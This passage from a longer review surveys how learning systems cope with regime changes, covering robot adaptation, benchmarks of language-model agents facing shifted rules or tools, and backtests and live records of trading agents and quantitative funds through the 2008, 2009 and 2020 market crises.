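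Later work suggests that simpler measures may often be enough. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Clare Lyle and colleagues (2024) argue that plasticity loss has several independent causes and that treating only one of them often fails. They found that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, worked well when combined with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

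In the image experiment, the damage built up over many changes, so the finding matters more for a system updated every month for years than for a newly trained policy facing its first break. An operator can avoid the problem by training a network from scratch, but there may be too little new data to do so right after a break.

### Robots that recover

Robots provide the best evidence of fast recovery. Antoine Cully and colleagues (*Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, 2015) prepared a six-legged robot for damage without planning for any particular kind. They used a simulation of the intact robot to collect about 13,000 gaits, which differed in how long each leg touched the ground, and recorded the speed of each. After being damaged, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured how fast it went. It used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits, then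 tried the most promising gait overall. It stopped when a gait's measured speed came close to the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

The robot found a working gait in less than two minutes after any of five injuries, including the loss of a leg. It could do this without diagnosing the injury, as long as some of its stored gaits worked without the damaged part and it could safely try enough of them to find one.

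*Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Anusha Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019) instead had the robot update its model of its own body, a neural network that predicts how the robot will move after each possible command. The robot plans with those predictions. During training, the researchers updated a copy of the network on a short stretch of recent movement, then scored its predictions of the movement that followed. This favored starting weights that needed only a small update to make the predictions accurate again. After training on carpet, turf and styrofoam, a small six-legged robot coped with a missing leg, a slope or a payload better than a robot whose model did not adapt.

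Ashish Kumar and colleagues (2021) built a four-legged robot that adapts to new conditions without updating any network weights. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, they trained a walking policy in simulation while varying the friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. The policy received a compressed description of these conditions, which a simulator can supply but a real robot can't measure directly. They then trained a second network to estimate the description from the last half second of movements and commands. If a leg moves less than usual after the same command, for example, the motor may be weak or the load heavy. On the real robot, this network revised its estimate about ten times a second.

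In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials with the second network and 52.1 percent without it. A version that received the true conditions succeeded in 76.2 percent, so relying on estimates lowered the success rate only slightly. The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70 percent of trials on the steps of a hiking trail, although it had not trained on stairs. A year later, Takahiro Miki and colleagues (2022) combined a similar sense of body movement with cameras and laser sensors, and their four-legged robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

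Varied training matters because a policy gains nothing by estimating something that never changes. If friction is the same in every training run, the policy can treat it as fixed, but if friction differs from run to run, the policy can do well only by estimating the current value from recent movement. It can then use the same method on a new floor. Placing the coins randomly in CoinRun helped for the same reason, because it made the coin's position useful to track.

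These robots also had advantages that many deployed policies lack. They received new observations many times a second, a stumble did little harm, and their designers could list the main things that might vary. A policy that makes one decision a day would need two months to collect as many observations as Kumar's robot used in half a second.

### When old experience becomes misleading

Kumar's robot adapts using a context only half a second long, so evidence from an old floor disappears almost at once. Agents for more complicated tasks need a longer record. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Michael Laskin and colleagues (2023) showed how to train such an agent. They recorded the full learning histories of reinforcement learning agents on many tasks, from poor early attempts to good performance, and trained a network to predict the next action in each history.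 On new tasks, the network improved from episode to episode with its weights frozen, because it had learned to continue histories in which an agent improves.

Run and Ding point out that if every history used in this kind of training comes from a task that stayed the same, the network may learn to always trust actions with high past rewards. After a change, it may copy the actions that earned the most before. Or it may respond late to new rewards that conflict with the old record, because the old record is so much longer.

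An agent that gives all its past rewards equal weight adjusts more slowly to a break when its record is longer. Suppose such an agent has tried action A 50 times, with an average reward of 80, and estimates that action B is worth 40. A break then cuts A's reward to 20. The agent needs another 100 tries of A before the average falls to 40. If it had tried A only 10 times before the break, it would need 20 more.

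Deleting old records can be a mistake because a past regime may return. Run and Ding propose judging each record by its effect on decisions. They define a record's value as the agent's expected future reward with the record in the context minus that reward without it. A record with a negative value is misleading, whatever its age. The agent can't compute this value directly because it doesn't know the current regime, but an experimenter can by comparing how the same agent performs with its full history, only its recent history, or a history cut exactly at the change.

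Few experiments change an agent's task partway through while letting it keep its history. According to the survey, many evaluations instead test an agent on a new task that stays the same throughout, or clear its history when the task changes. An agent can pass either test without being able to tell which of its records are out of date.

Researchers have tested large language models on versions of this problem from psychology, such as the Wisconsin card-sorting task. In this task, a participant matches cards by a hidden rule, learns only whether each match was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all but one of the models tested outperformed the human participants and came close to the best possible strategy. But most of these models' errors came from sticking to a rule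 that no longer applied, while people made more errors of other kinds.

Centaur, a language model trained to reproduce human choices in psychology experiments, had weaker results. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a test in which Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and the better option changed at trial 50. In some runs Centaur never switched, even though its training data included a similar task with several reversals. Because Centaur is meant to imitate people rather than earn rewards, this is mainly a failure of imitation.

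### Language-model agents in changing environments

Tests from 2026 use longer and more realistic tasks and show partial recovery more often than total failure. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had agents choose among four actions of increasing strength in simulated cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined the best action, and the agents could test invented cases to discover the rule. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and the effect of a third reversed.

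The agents' scores are on a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice earns 100. Six of the eight models had learned to score well above random before the change, and they lost 27 points on average in the first batch of cases after it. In the last two batches, they were still between 7 and 19 points below their earlier level. The best model overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 67 points across the whole test. The test did not include the largest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which might recover better.

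The agents often failed to revise their account of the rule. The researchers asked for it before and after the change, and the two answers were identical in 36 percent of eligible episodes. Agents missed reversals more often than replaced factors. In 18 percent of episodes they identified the replaced factor but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4 percent. Learning that a new factor matters seems to be easier than learning that a familiar one now has the opposite effect.

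When Wang and colleagues required the agents to try more cases, the average number of distinct trials rose from 34 to 54, but the score fell by 2 points. Letting the agents keep a record of the cases they had already decided raised the score by 9 points. The agents could use good evidence when they had it, but they were poor at choosing what to test. Repeating a trial from before the change is useful because a different result is direct evidence of a break. Most models described the change more accurately in episodes where they repeated more old trials.

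An agent can also protect itself by hedging. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three interchangeable groups of tools for scheduling meetings. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. At turn 40, Ye split each session into copies. In one copy the same group kept working, in another an earlier group started to work again, and in the third a group that had never worked before took over. The agents completed these shares of the turns that followed:

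| Model | No switch | Return of an earlier group | Group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best largely because it called several groups in the same turn, so it usually included one that worked. This requires extra calls, but it reduces the harm from a change the agent hasn't detected. The other models more often settled into a fixed routine, which was sometimes the wrong one.

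Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to move to another group after a failure. Ye scored each model by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each switch. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models barely improved. The instruction suits a world in which a tool either always works or always fails. If working tools sometimes failed by chance, an agent that followed it would keep abandoning them.

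Ye suggests that remedies for loss of plasticity might also help agents that get stuck in a routine. However, these agents' weights do not change during a session, so something other than loss of plasticity must keep them stuck within one. Training might still help by teaching them to respond better to failure, rather than by restoring a lost ability to learn.

Success rates can leave out much of the extra work agents do to adapt. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 software tools with meaningless names and a series of five tasks. Between tasks, seven of the names rotated among their tools without notice. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all five tasks in every session, with or without the rotation, but the rotation raised its average number of actions from 116 to 194. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every session without the rotation and 90 percent with it, and the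 sessions it completed took 152 actions instead of 81. Across 15 models, the completion rate fell from 32 to 23 percent.

The agents could have recovered with far fewer calls. If an agent calls the old name of its file reader and a network test runs instead, it can call the old name of the network test next, and repeat this with each tool that runs until it reaches the file reader. With seven names in the rotation, this takes at most six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has been renamed is 71 percent, so this method averages about 4 extra calls per task, or 17 over the four rotations in a session. Sonnet 5 used 78 extra actions and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 72.

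That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the method is sure to work only for an agent that has already identified all 28 tools, and each model had used about 21 or 22 by the end of the first task. Still, neither model consistently found the shortcut in later tasks, and both searched mostly by trial and error. Sonnet 5 also called outdated names 2.3 times per task. Saved notes raised the completion rate under rotation by an average of 14 percentage points in the four models tested with them, but they made Claude Sonnet 4.5 call outdated names slightly more often.

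In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that an agent could already solve and made an assumption behind the solution false, for example by making a folder read-only. They made the change before the task began, not partway through, and the agents had to discover as they worked that their habits from training were out of date.

On one set of 140 tasks, average success across seven models fell from 84 to 53 percent when the environment changed. The researchers kept only changes that made the original solution fail, so the drop measures how hard it is to adapt, not how often ordinary software changes break an agent. When the instructions described the change, the models recovered an average of 72 percent of the lost success. An operator who knows about a change can therefore help a great deal by telling the agent about it.

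When the change was not announced, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each detected it in about 80 percent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78 percent of attempts and Grok in only 47 percent. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether varied training helps language-model agents as it helps robots. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36 to 57 percent on ordinary test tasks, but only from 7 to 11 percent on altered ones. They then trained it on 4,000 of the ordinary tasks together with altered versions of them. Its success rate reached 29 percent on altered test tasks and 60 percent on ordinary ones.

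Training the model to label each action by its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, further raised success on altered tasks to 38 percent. Varied training helped much less on a harder set of tasks from a different source, where it raised success after a change from 2.7 to only 5.0 percent.

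## Backtests of learned trading agents through the 2008 and 2020 crashes

Developers of trading agents mostly rely on backtests, which replay past markets, rather than experiments. They have only a few real crashes to learn from, whereas robot designers can simulate thousands of different floors and injuries. In backtests, several reinforcement learning agents performed well through March 2020, and one stock-selection method made exceptional profits in 2008. Agents built on language models have done worse in stricter tests. When tested on the 2020 crash, they had sold most of their shares by the bottom and bought back late.

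### How a backtest runs

To backtest a trading agent, a researcher splits historical data into three consecutive periods. The agent trains on the first, and the researcher tunes its settings on the second and tests it on the third, which should contain the crash. For each day of the test period, a program gives the agent the prices, news and holdings known at that point, fills its orders at a historical price, subtracts a trading cost and updates the portfolio's value. From the daily values, the researcher calculates the total return, the Sharpe ratio and the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

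The fill price a backtest assumes matters most in a crash. An agent that reacts to closing prices can't trade until the next morning, and in March 2020 prices often moved several percent overnight. If the backtest fills orders at the close the agent has just observed, the agent avoids the overnight move that a real trader would have suffered.

### Reinforcement learning agents in March 2020

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (written in 2020, posted version dated 2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained three agents to trade the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Each agent used a different learning algorithm (PPO, A2C or DDPG). Every quarter, the system retrained all three and chose the one with the best Sharpe ratio over the previous three months to trade next. From January 2016 to May 8, 2020, this ensemble gained 70.4 percent with a maximum drawdown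 of 9.7 percent, while the Dow gained 38.6 percent with a maximum drawdown of 37.1 percent.

The learned policies did not make the decision to leave the market. A hand-set rule sold every share when a turbulence index rose above a threshold, and it blocked new purchases until the index fell back. Mark Kritzman and Yuanzhen Li had proposed the index as a tool for managing risk in 2010. Its formula is

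turbulence = (y − μ) Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)′

where y is the list of today's returns and μ the list of their historical averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each return varies and how closely the returns move together. The index is the squared distance between today's returns and their averages, scaled by the inverse of that matrix. For two assets whose returns are a and b standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ, it becomes

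turbulence = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two stocks have average daily returns of zero, standard deviations of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.8. If both fall by 3 percent, the index is (9 + 9 − 14.4)/0.36, or 10. If one rises by 3 percent and the other falls by 3 percent, the index is 90, because stocks that usually move together rarely diverge so far. The index's long-run average is 2, the number of assets.

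The index therefore measures how unusual a day is, not how bad. It is 10 when one stock gains 1 percent and the other loses 1 percent, when both lose 3 percent, and when both gain 3 percent, so a rule based on it can keep an agent out of a sharp recovery. The Dow rose by 11 percent on March 24, 2020, and the index is about as high for such a jump as for an equal fall. Still, the rule has a sound basis, since a detector can pick up a jump in volatility within days.

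Yang and colleagues don't give the threshold's value. They also didn't test the agents without the rule or test a plain index portfolio with the rule, which might also have avoided much of the crash, so their results can't show how much the learning added. Even with the rule in force, all three agents had negative Sharpe ratios in the January to March 2020 trial used to choose which of them would trade next.

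*Detecting and adapting to crisis pattern with context based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that itself decided how to divide money between three existing investment strategies and cash. Its inputs included recent returns and volatility, an index of investors' risk aversion, an index of economic surprises, and the correlation between stocks and bonds. It was trained on data from 2010 to 2015, which excluded the 2008 crisis. In the test, from January 2018 to March 2020, it usually held either a single strategy or only cash. It switched to cash by mistake in late 2019. It switched to cash again during the March 2020 crash and reinvested at the end of that month. Its total return over the test period was 21 percent.

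That figure belongs to the best of 32 versions, which the researchers compared on the test period itself. Over 2.25 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1/√2.25, or 0.67. If 32 unrelated agents had no skill, the best of them would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4 on average. The 32 versions were closely related, which reduces this effect, and many of them beat the best single strategy. But they all faced the same crash, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

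In *Deep Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning for Financial Portfolio Management*, Soleymani and Paquet (2021) tested DeepPocket, an agent that divided money between cash and the shares of 28 large companies. It kept learning by updating its networks every day on the latest eleven days of data. Over the 90 trading days ending March 24, 2020, its Sharpe ratio was 2.3, compared with −3.2 for the S&P 500.

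This would be strong evidence for online updating if DeepPocket's other results were more believable. In a test from November 2013 to March 2014, it gained 79.6 percent, while the S&P 500 rose by about 4 percent. DeepPocket could not borrow or bet on falling prices, so it would have had to earn 0.65 percent a day just by choosing among large stocks. Gains that large are often a sign of an error such as look-ahead, in which a backtest uses information that was not yet available. The reported drawdowns are odd too. The portfolio rose consistently in the same test, yet its published maximum drawdown is 43.7 percent. That is close to the gain as a share of the final value (0.796/1.796, or 44.3 percent), so the published figure probably measures the rise. The 39.5 percent reported for the test that included the 2020 crash is therefore not comparable with the market's fall.

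All three backtests also stopped before the market had fully recovered. DeepPocket's test ended one day after the market's low, and the test by Benhamou and colleagues ended a week later. The ensemble's test ended on May 8, when American stocks had regained only part of their losses. A system that sold everything in February and never bought again would have looked excellent on any of these dates.

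Reinforcement learning did less well in a longer test. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtesting system called FINSABER that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later dropped out of the market. In one test, they picked five stocks from the S&P 500 at random each year and had every method trade each stock separately. These were the average results for buying and holding and for two of the algorithms in the Dow ensemble:

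| Method | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 35.1% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 3.3% | 18.4% | 0.18 |
| A2C | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.09 |

The agents had smaller drawdowns, but their returns were so much lower that they did worse even after adjusting for risk. Trading one stock at a time is harder than managing a portfolio, so this doesn't refute the Dow result. But a small drawdown alone is weak evidence of skill, since an agent can achieve one by holding fewer shares.

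### Stock selection in 2008

A learned policy can also profit from a crisis. In *Deep Neural Networks, Gradient-Boosted Trees, Random Forests*, Christopher Krauss, Xuan Anh Do and Nicolas Huck (2017) trained models to predict from a stock's past returns whether it would beat the median S&P 500 stock the next day. Each day, the simulated portfolio bought the ten stocks with the best forecasts and sold short the ten with the worst, borrowing and selling them to profit if they fell. From 1992 to 2015, a combination of the models earned about 0.45 percent a day before trading costs and 0.25 percent after. Profits were exceptionally high during the financial crisis.

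The portfolio held equal amounts in purchases and short sales, so it could profit without a rising market as long as its purchases did better than its short sales. In the crisis, the differences between stocks' returns became much larger. If every such difference triples, the portfolio earns three times as much with forecasts that are no more accurate. Investors who urgently needed cash also pushed some prices down too far, and part of the fall reversed within days. The models could exploit these reversals because they relied heavily on returns over the last few days.

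The models trained on about three years of data, then traded for about a year before being retrained. Most of what they had learned by the autumn of 2008 therefore came from calmer markets. The relation they used held through the crisis and became more profitable. A frozen policy can do very well after a regime break if the relations it uses still hold, but its designers may have no way of knowing in advance that they will.

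A real fund would have struggled to earn all of this profit. The simulation used the same cost per trade throughout, but real trading costs rose sharply in the crisis. American regulators also banned short selling in about 800 financial stocks from September 19 to October 8, 2008. The simulated profits declined in later years, perhaps because more traders had started to exploit the same patterns.

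### Language-model agents in the 2020 crash

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) is the most detailed test of language-model agents. It tested six models in 91 runs over three periods of the American stock market. The periods were the crash and rebound of 2020, the slow decline of 2022 and the rising market from January to November 2026. Every fifth trading day, after the close, a model received prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and recent headlines for 56 large companies. It replied with orders, which the program filled at the next morning's opening price after adding costs. The models could not borrow or sell short in the main test.

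Each model traded through the periods in two ways. In named play, the data included the real company names and dates. In blind play, codes replaced the names and dates, and prices started at 100. These changes made it harder for a model to recognize a period from its training data.

The agents held on average 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 2020. They held 14 percent at the low on March 23 and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The agents reacted to the crash, so this was not stale persistence, but they reacted late to the fall and even later to the recovery.

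Selling reduced the agents' losses during the fall. In a side experiment with two of the models, the agents lost 16.6 percent between the peak and the low, about half as much as an index fund. But selling hurt their returns afterwards. If an index falls from 100 to 67 and then returns to 100, an investor who sells everything at 80 and buys back at 90 ends with 89. The two models' losses were about the same when Wang removed the headlines, so reading the news gave them no measurable protection, though that comparison rests on only six pairs of runs.

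The average returns in blind play, with some simple alternatives, were:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |
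| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| All 56 stocks, equally weighted | 40.1% | −12.4% | 11.4% |

The trend-following rule compares moving averages of each stock's price and makes no forecast. It beat every agent in 2020, but its return of 67.4 percent overstates how well the rule works. The 56 companies are today's largest, so the list favors stocks that went on to do well, which most benefits a rule that holds on to winners. It was also the best of five simple rules, and the other four earned between 2.2 and 27.6 percent that year. In the FINSABER test with randomly chosen stocks, a different trend-following rule earned only 2.5 percent a year, less than half as much as buying and holding. The evidence that the language models timed the crash badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that trend following is a good strategy in a crash.

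In 2022 all six models lost less than the index fund, mainly because they held only 44 percent of their money in stocks on average. To look for skill, Wang estimated how much of each run's return came from exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks, and called the remainder alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and alpha averaged −2.3 percent a year. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sectors on the same days.

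In a smaller experiment, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half of its money in cash as a simple fallback. This raised its return by 24.3 percentage points in 2022, during a long decline, but lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, when prices recovered within months.

Giving the agents more freedom didn't solve the problem either. Allowing three models to sell short raised their returns by 9.0 points in 2022 but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020, because they sold short after the crash. The stocks they shorted then beat the index by 2.2 percent over the next five days. No model borrowed even when it could, so debt did not amplify their losses.

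### Other tests of language-model agents

Li and colleagues used FINSABER to test two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The FinMem paper had reported a gain of 61.8 percent on Tesla stock over six months. When Li and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 19.9 percent with GPT-4o mini and 5.3 percent with GPT-4o.

They also grouped calendar years by the S&P 500's return and calculated average Sharpe ratios for each group. In bear years, when the index lost at least 20 percent, the average was −0.97 for FinMem, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.28 for buying and holding. ARIMA, a statistical forecasting method that predates language models by decades, had a positive average in every group.

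These bear-market figures probably describe only 2008, because 2022 fell just short of the cutoff. The grouping also misses the 2020 crash, because the index ended that year about 15 percent higher than it began, which makes 2020 a sideways year. Classifying markets by calendar year is too coarse to show how an agent handles a five-week crash.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 newer models on 20 Dow stocks from March to June 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and two open GPT-OSS models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and four versions of Qwen3. Eight of them earned more than an equal-weight portfolio that never traded, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns, between 11.2 and 14.9 percent compared with the portfolio's 15.2 percent. The differences in return were small, and the backtest did not include trading costs.

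Chen and colleagues also looked at two other four-month windows. Every agent did worse than the passive portfolio in the falling market of January to April 2025 and better in the rising market of May to August. In Wang's study, by contrast, the agents lost less than the index in falling markets and mostly lagged it in rising ones. The two studies used different models, stocks, costs and trading schedules, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear, but it suggests that language-model agents are not reliably cautious in falling markets.

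### Reasons to distrust a good backtest

Look-ahead, the use of information before it was available, can make a losing strategy look profitable in a backtest. Wang tested a rule that bought stocks after good earnings news and sold them short after bad news. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so an evening headline can trigger a trade at that afternoon's closing price. With this error, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade. When each trade was made at the next opening after the headline was published, the rule lost 0.067 percent per trade. The Dow ensemble seems to have a milder form of the problem, because its turbulence index uses the day's closing prices and the simulation fills orders at those same prices.

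Language models can also have memorized the test period. Given no market data, GPT-5.6 Luna identified fairly accurately which stocks had risen and fallen over particular weeks of 2022. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the true one, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended.

Yet the model does not seem to have used this memory to trade. If it had, it should have done better in named play than in blind play in both years. It did in 2020, when its average return was 14.4 percent in named play and 0.9 percent in blind play, but in 2022 it lost 9.7 percent in named play and only 3.7 percent in blind play. A more likely explanation is that GPT-5.6 Luna held more stock when it saw real names, which raised its return in 2020 and lowered it in 2022.

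Blind play can't entirely prevent a model from using its memory of the crashes, because it might recognize the 2020 crash from the shape of the price series. Chen and colleagues avoided this by testing on recent months, but such a test excludes 2008 and 2020. Every current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both crashes, so none can be given a completely clean backtest on either. This matters little for the poor results, since memory should have helped the agents.

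Repeating a backtest doesn't make up for the small number of crashes. Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary by chance. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. But every run through 2020 tests the agent on the same crash, which had an unusually fast fall and recovery. Benhamou and colleagues point out that the 2008 crisis was much slower in both directions. An agent that waits for a month of good returns before buying again might do well in a crash like 2008 but miss most of the rebound in one like 2020.

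Testing on a single crash also makes it easy to choose a threshold in hindsight. If a researcher tries ten turbulence thresholds on data that include March 2020, one of them will probably make the agent sell early and buy back near the low. That result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in the next crash. A fairer test would choose the threshold on data from 2008 and apply it unchanged to 2020.

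Publication also selects for good results. Suppose 20 teams each build an agent with no skill, and each agent has an independent 10 percent chance of looking good in March 2020. The chance that at least one looks good is 88 percent, and the teams whose agents look good are the most likely to publish. No one knows how many failed backtests go unpublished, so researchers cannot correct for them precisely.

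Prices in these backtests do not react to the agent's trades. Yang and colleagues assume that their trades leave the market unaffected and cost a constant 0.1 percent, which is reasonable for a small account in calm markets. Wang adds a cost equal to a stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. For an order of 1 percent of the volume, this cost is 0.1 percent when daily volatility is 1 percent and 0.5 percent when it is 5 percent. An agent that sells everything in a crash therefore makes its largest trades when trading is most expensive.

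Even this formula covers only the agent's own cost. If many funds used the same turbulence index with similar thresholds, they would all try to sell on the same day and would not get the prices assumed in the backtest.

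## How quantitative funds fared in live crises

In 2020 one fund run by Renaissance Technologies, the largest quantitative hedge fund firm, gained 76 percent, while another of its funds lost 32 percent. Live records like these avoid some of the weaknesses of backtests, because funds trade at actual market prices and cannot rerun a crash with a better threshold. Among losses with a known cause, several of the worst came while the market was recovering.

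### The limits of fund records

A quantitative or systematic fund trades by rules that a computer carries out. Managers keep these rules secret, so an outsider usually can't tell whether an algorithm learned them from data or a person wrote them. Even identifying which funds are systematic is hard. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared systematic hedge funds with discretionary ones, whose managers make the decisions themselves. Only half of the funds had declared their type, so the researchers classified the others by the words in their descriptions. Harvey later wrote for Research Affiliates that the word "quant" did not separate the two groups.

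Hedge funds also report to databases voluntarily, and a failing fund may stop. Suppose 10 of 100 funds lose half their money in a crash and stop reporting, while the other 90 lose 5 percent. The true average loss is 9.5 percent, but the database shows 5 percent.

Over the long run, systematic funds have done about as well as discretionary ones or better. According to LeCompte's summary in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, systematic macro funds, which trade on broad economic trends, had an average alpha of 4.9 percent a year from 1996 to 2014, compared with 1.6 percent for discretionary macro funds. Among stock funds, the averages were 1.1 percent for systematic funds and 1.2 percent for discretionary ones. These averages combine calm years with crises. Several of the researchers worked for Man Group, which sells systematic funds.

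Simona Abis used a classifier trained on prospectuses to sort American stock mutual funds into quantitative and discretionary, and examined recessions separately. Discretionary managers mostly picked stocks in expansions and shifted towards timing the market in recessions. Quantitative funds kept picking stocks in both, and their trades overlapped more than those of discretionary funds. This inflexibility resembles stale persistence, but it hurts investors only if the discretionary managers time the market well.

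### The momentum crash of 2009

Momentum investing is the best-documented case because the rule is public. *Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2014) studies a version in which an investor ranks stocks each month by their returns over the past year, excluding the latest month, then buys the top tenth (the winners) and sells short the bottom tenth (the losers). The rule is simpler than most learned policies, but it rebuilds the portfolio each month from a moving window of data, so it too relies on outdated data after a break.

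From 1927 to early 2013, the winners beat the losers by an average of 17.9 percentage points a year. In 2009 the portfolio had three of its ten worst months on record:

| Month | Momentum portfolio | Stock market |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | −42.3% | +9.0% |
| April 2009 | −45.5% | +10.2% |
| August 2009 | −30.5% | +3.3% |

An investor who kept the position in proportion to the remaining capital would have lost 69 percent in March and April alone.

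The losses came from the rebound. By the beginning of March, the stocks in the loser group, which included Citigroup, Bank of America, Ford and General Motors, had fallen an average of 84 percent from their peaks. The winners were companies that people still needed in a recession, such as the car-parts retailer AutoZone. The two groups differed greatly in beta, the percentage a stock tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. After large market falls, the losers' beta can rise above 3 and the winners' can drop below 0.5. If the market then rises by 10 percent, the losers gain 30 percent and the winners 5 percent, so the portfolio loses 25 percent. A portfolio fitted to the falling market was, in effect, a large bet against a recovery.

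The loss in April was nearly twice as large as this example implies, partly because the shares of a company close to bankruptcy work like an option. Suppose a company has assets worth 105 and debts of 100, so its shares are worth about 5. If the assets gain 5 percent, the shares roughly double, but the shareholders can lose only 5, however far the assets fall. In bear markets, the momentum portfolio lost about 1.5 percent for every 1 percent the market rose but gained only 0.7 percent for every 1 percent it fell. Debt can't be the whole explanation, though, because Daniel and Moskowitz found the same pattern in currencies and commodities.

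These returns are for a research portfolio and exclude trading costs. Live funds seem to have lost heavily too. *The Battering of Quants* (Elfenbein, 2009) quotes a news report of JPMorgan data suggesting that American quantitative momentum managers might have lost 27 percent in April, the most since at least 1993.

### Scaling positions by recent volatility

Daniel and Moskowitz found that buying enough of a stock index to cancel the portfolio's negative beta did not improve performance when they estimated beta using only past data. Earlier research had found an improvement, but it estimated each month's beta partly from the months that followed, which investors could not have done at the time.

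A simpler remedy worked much better. Barroso and Santa-Clara (2015), in *Momentum has its moments*, kept the same stocks but changed the size of the position:

position = target volatility / recent volatility

The investor estimates recent volatility from the portfolio's daily returns over about six months. If the target volatility is 12 percent a year and recent volatility is 48 percent, the investor takes a quarter of the normal position, and a monthly loss of 45.5 percent becomes about 11 percent. Over the whole history, scaling positions this way nearly doubled the Sharpe ratio, from 0.53 to 0.97, and almost eliminated the crashes.

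The scaling rule relies on volatility, which is much easier to measure quickly than average return. It does not have to predict the rebound or detect that the relation between past and future returns has changed. It works partly because momentum crashes unfold over months and usually begin when volatility is already high. It would do little against a crash that struck on the first day after a calm period.

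Daniel and Moskowitz also forecast the strategy's average return, and set the position in proportion to

expected return / volatility²

When volatility doubles and the expected return stays the same, this rule cuts the position to a quarter, while Barroso and Santa-Clara's cuts it to half. It also cuts the position when the market has fallen over the past two years, because momentum tends to earn less then. The rule more than doubled the Sharpe ratio of the unscaled strategy and also outperformed a strategy scaled by volatility alone.

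Both remedies came after 2009, so they may partly reflect hindsight. Daniel and Moskowitz checked for this by testing their remedy on each quarter-century of American data, on foreign stock markets and on other kinds of assets, and it helped in all of them. But the warning signs are imperfect. In January 2001 momentum lost 49 percent even though the market had risen over the previous two years.

Volatility scaling has worked for momentum strategies, but it doesn't work for every fund. Momentum loses most in a rebound, when volatility is often still high, so holding a smaller position when volatility is high limits the loss. An ordinary stock fund recovers its losses in the rebound, so the same rule would make it miss some of the recovery. Volatility-control funds may also move prices if many of them sell at once.

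### The pandemic year

The first weeks of the pandemic looked like a success for machine learning. Eurekahedge, a data company, tracked an index of 23 hedge funds that used AI, and Wealth Professional's *Market turmoil forces AI funds to adjust* gives its returns:

| | February 2020 | March 2020 | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hedge funds | −2.62% | +2.11% | −0.6% |
| All hedge funds | −1.87% | −6.11% | −7.9% |
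| S&P 500 | −8.41% | −12.51% | −19.9% |

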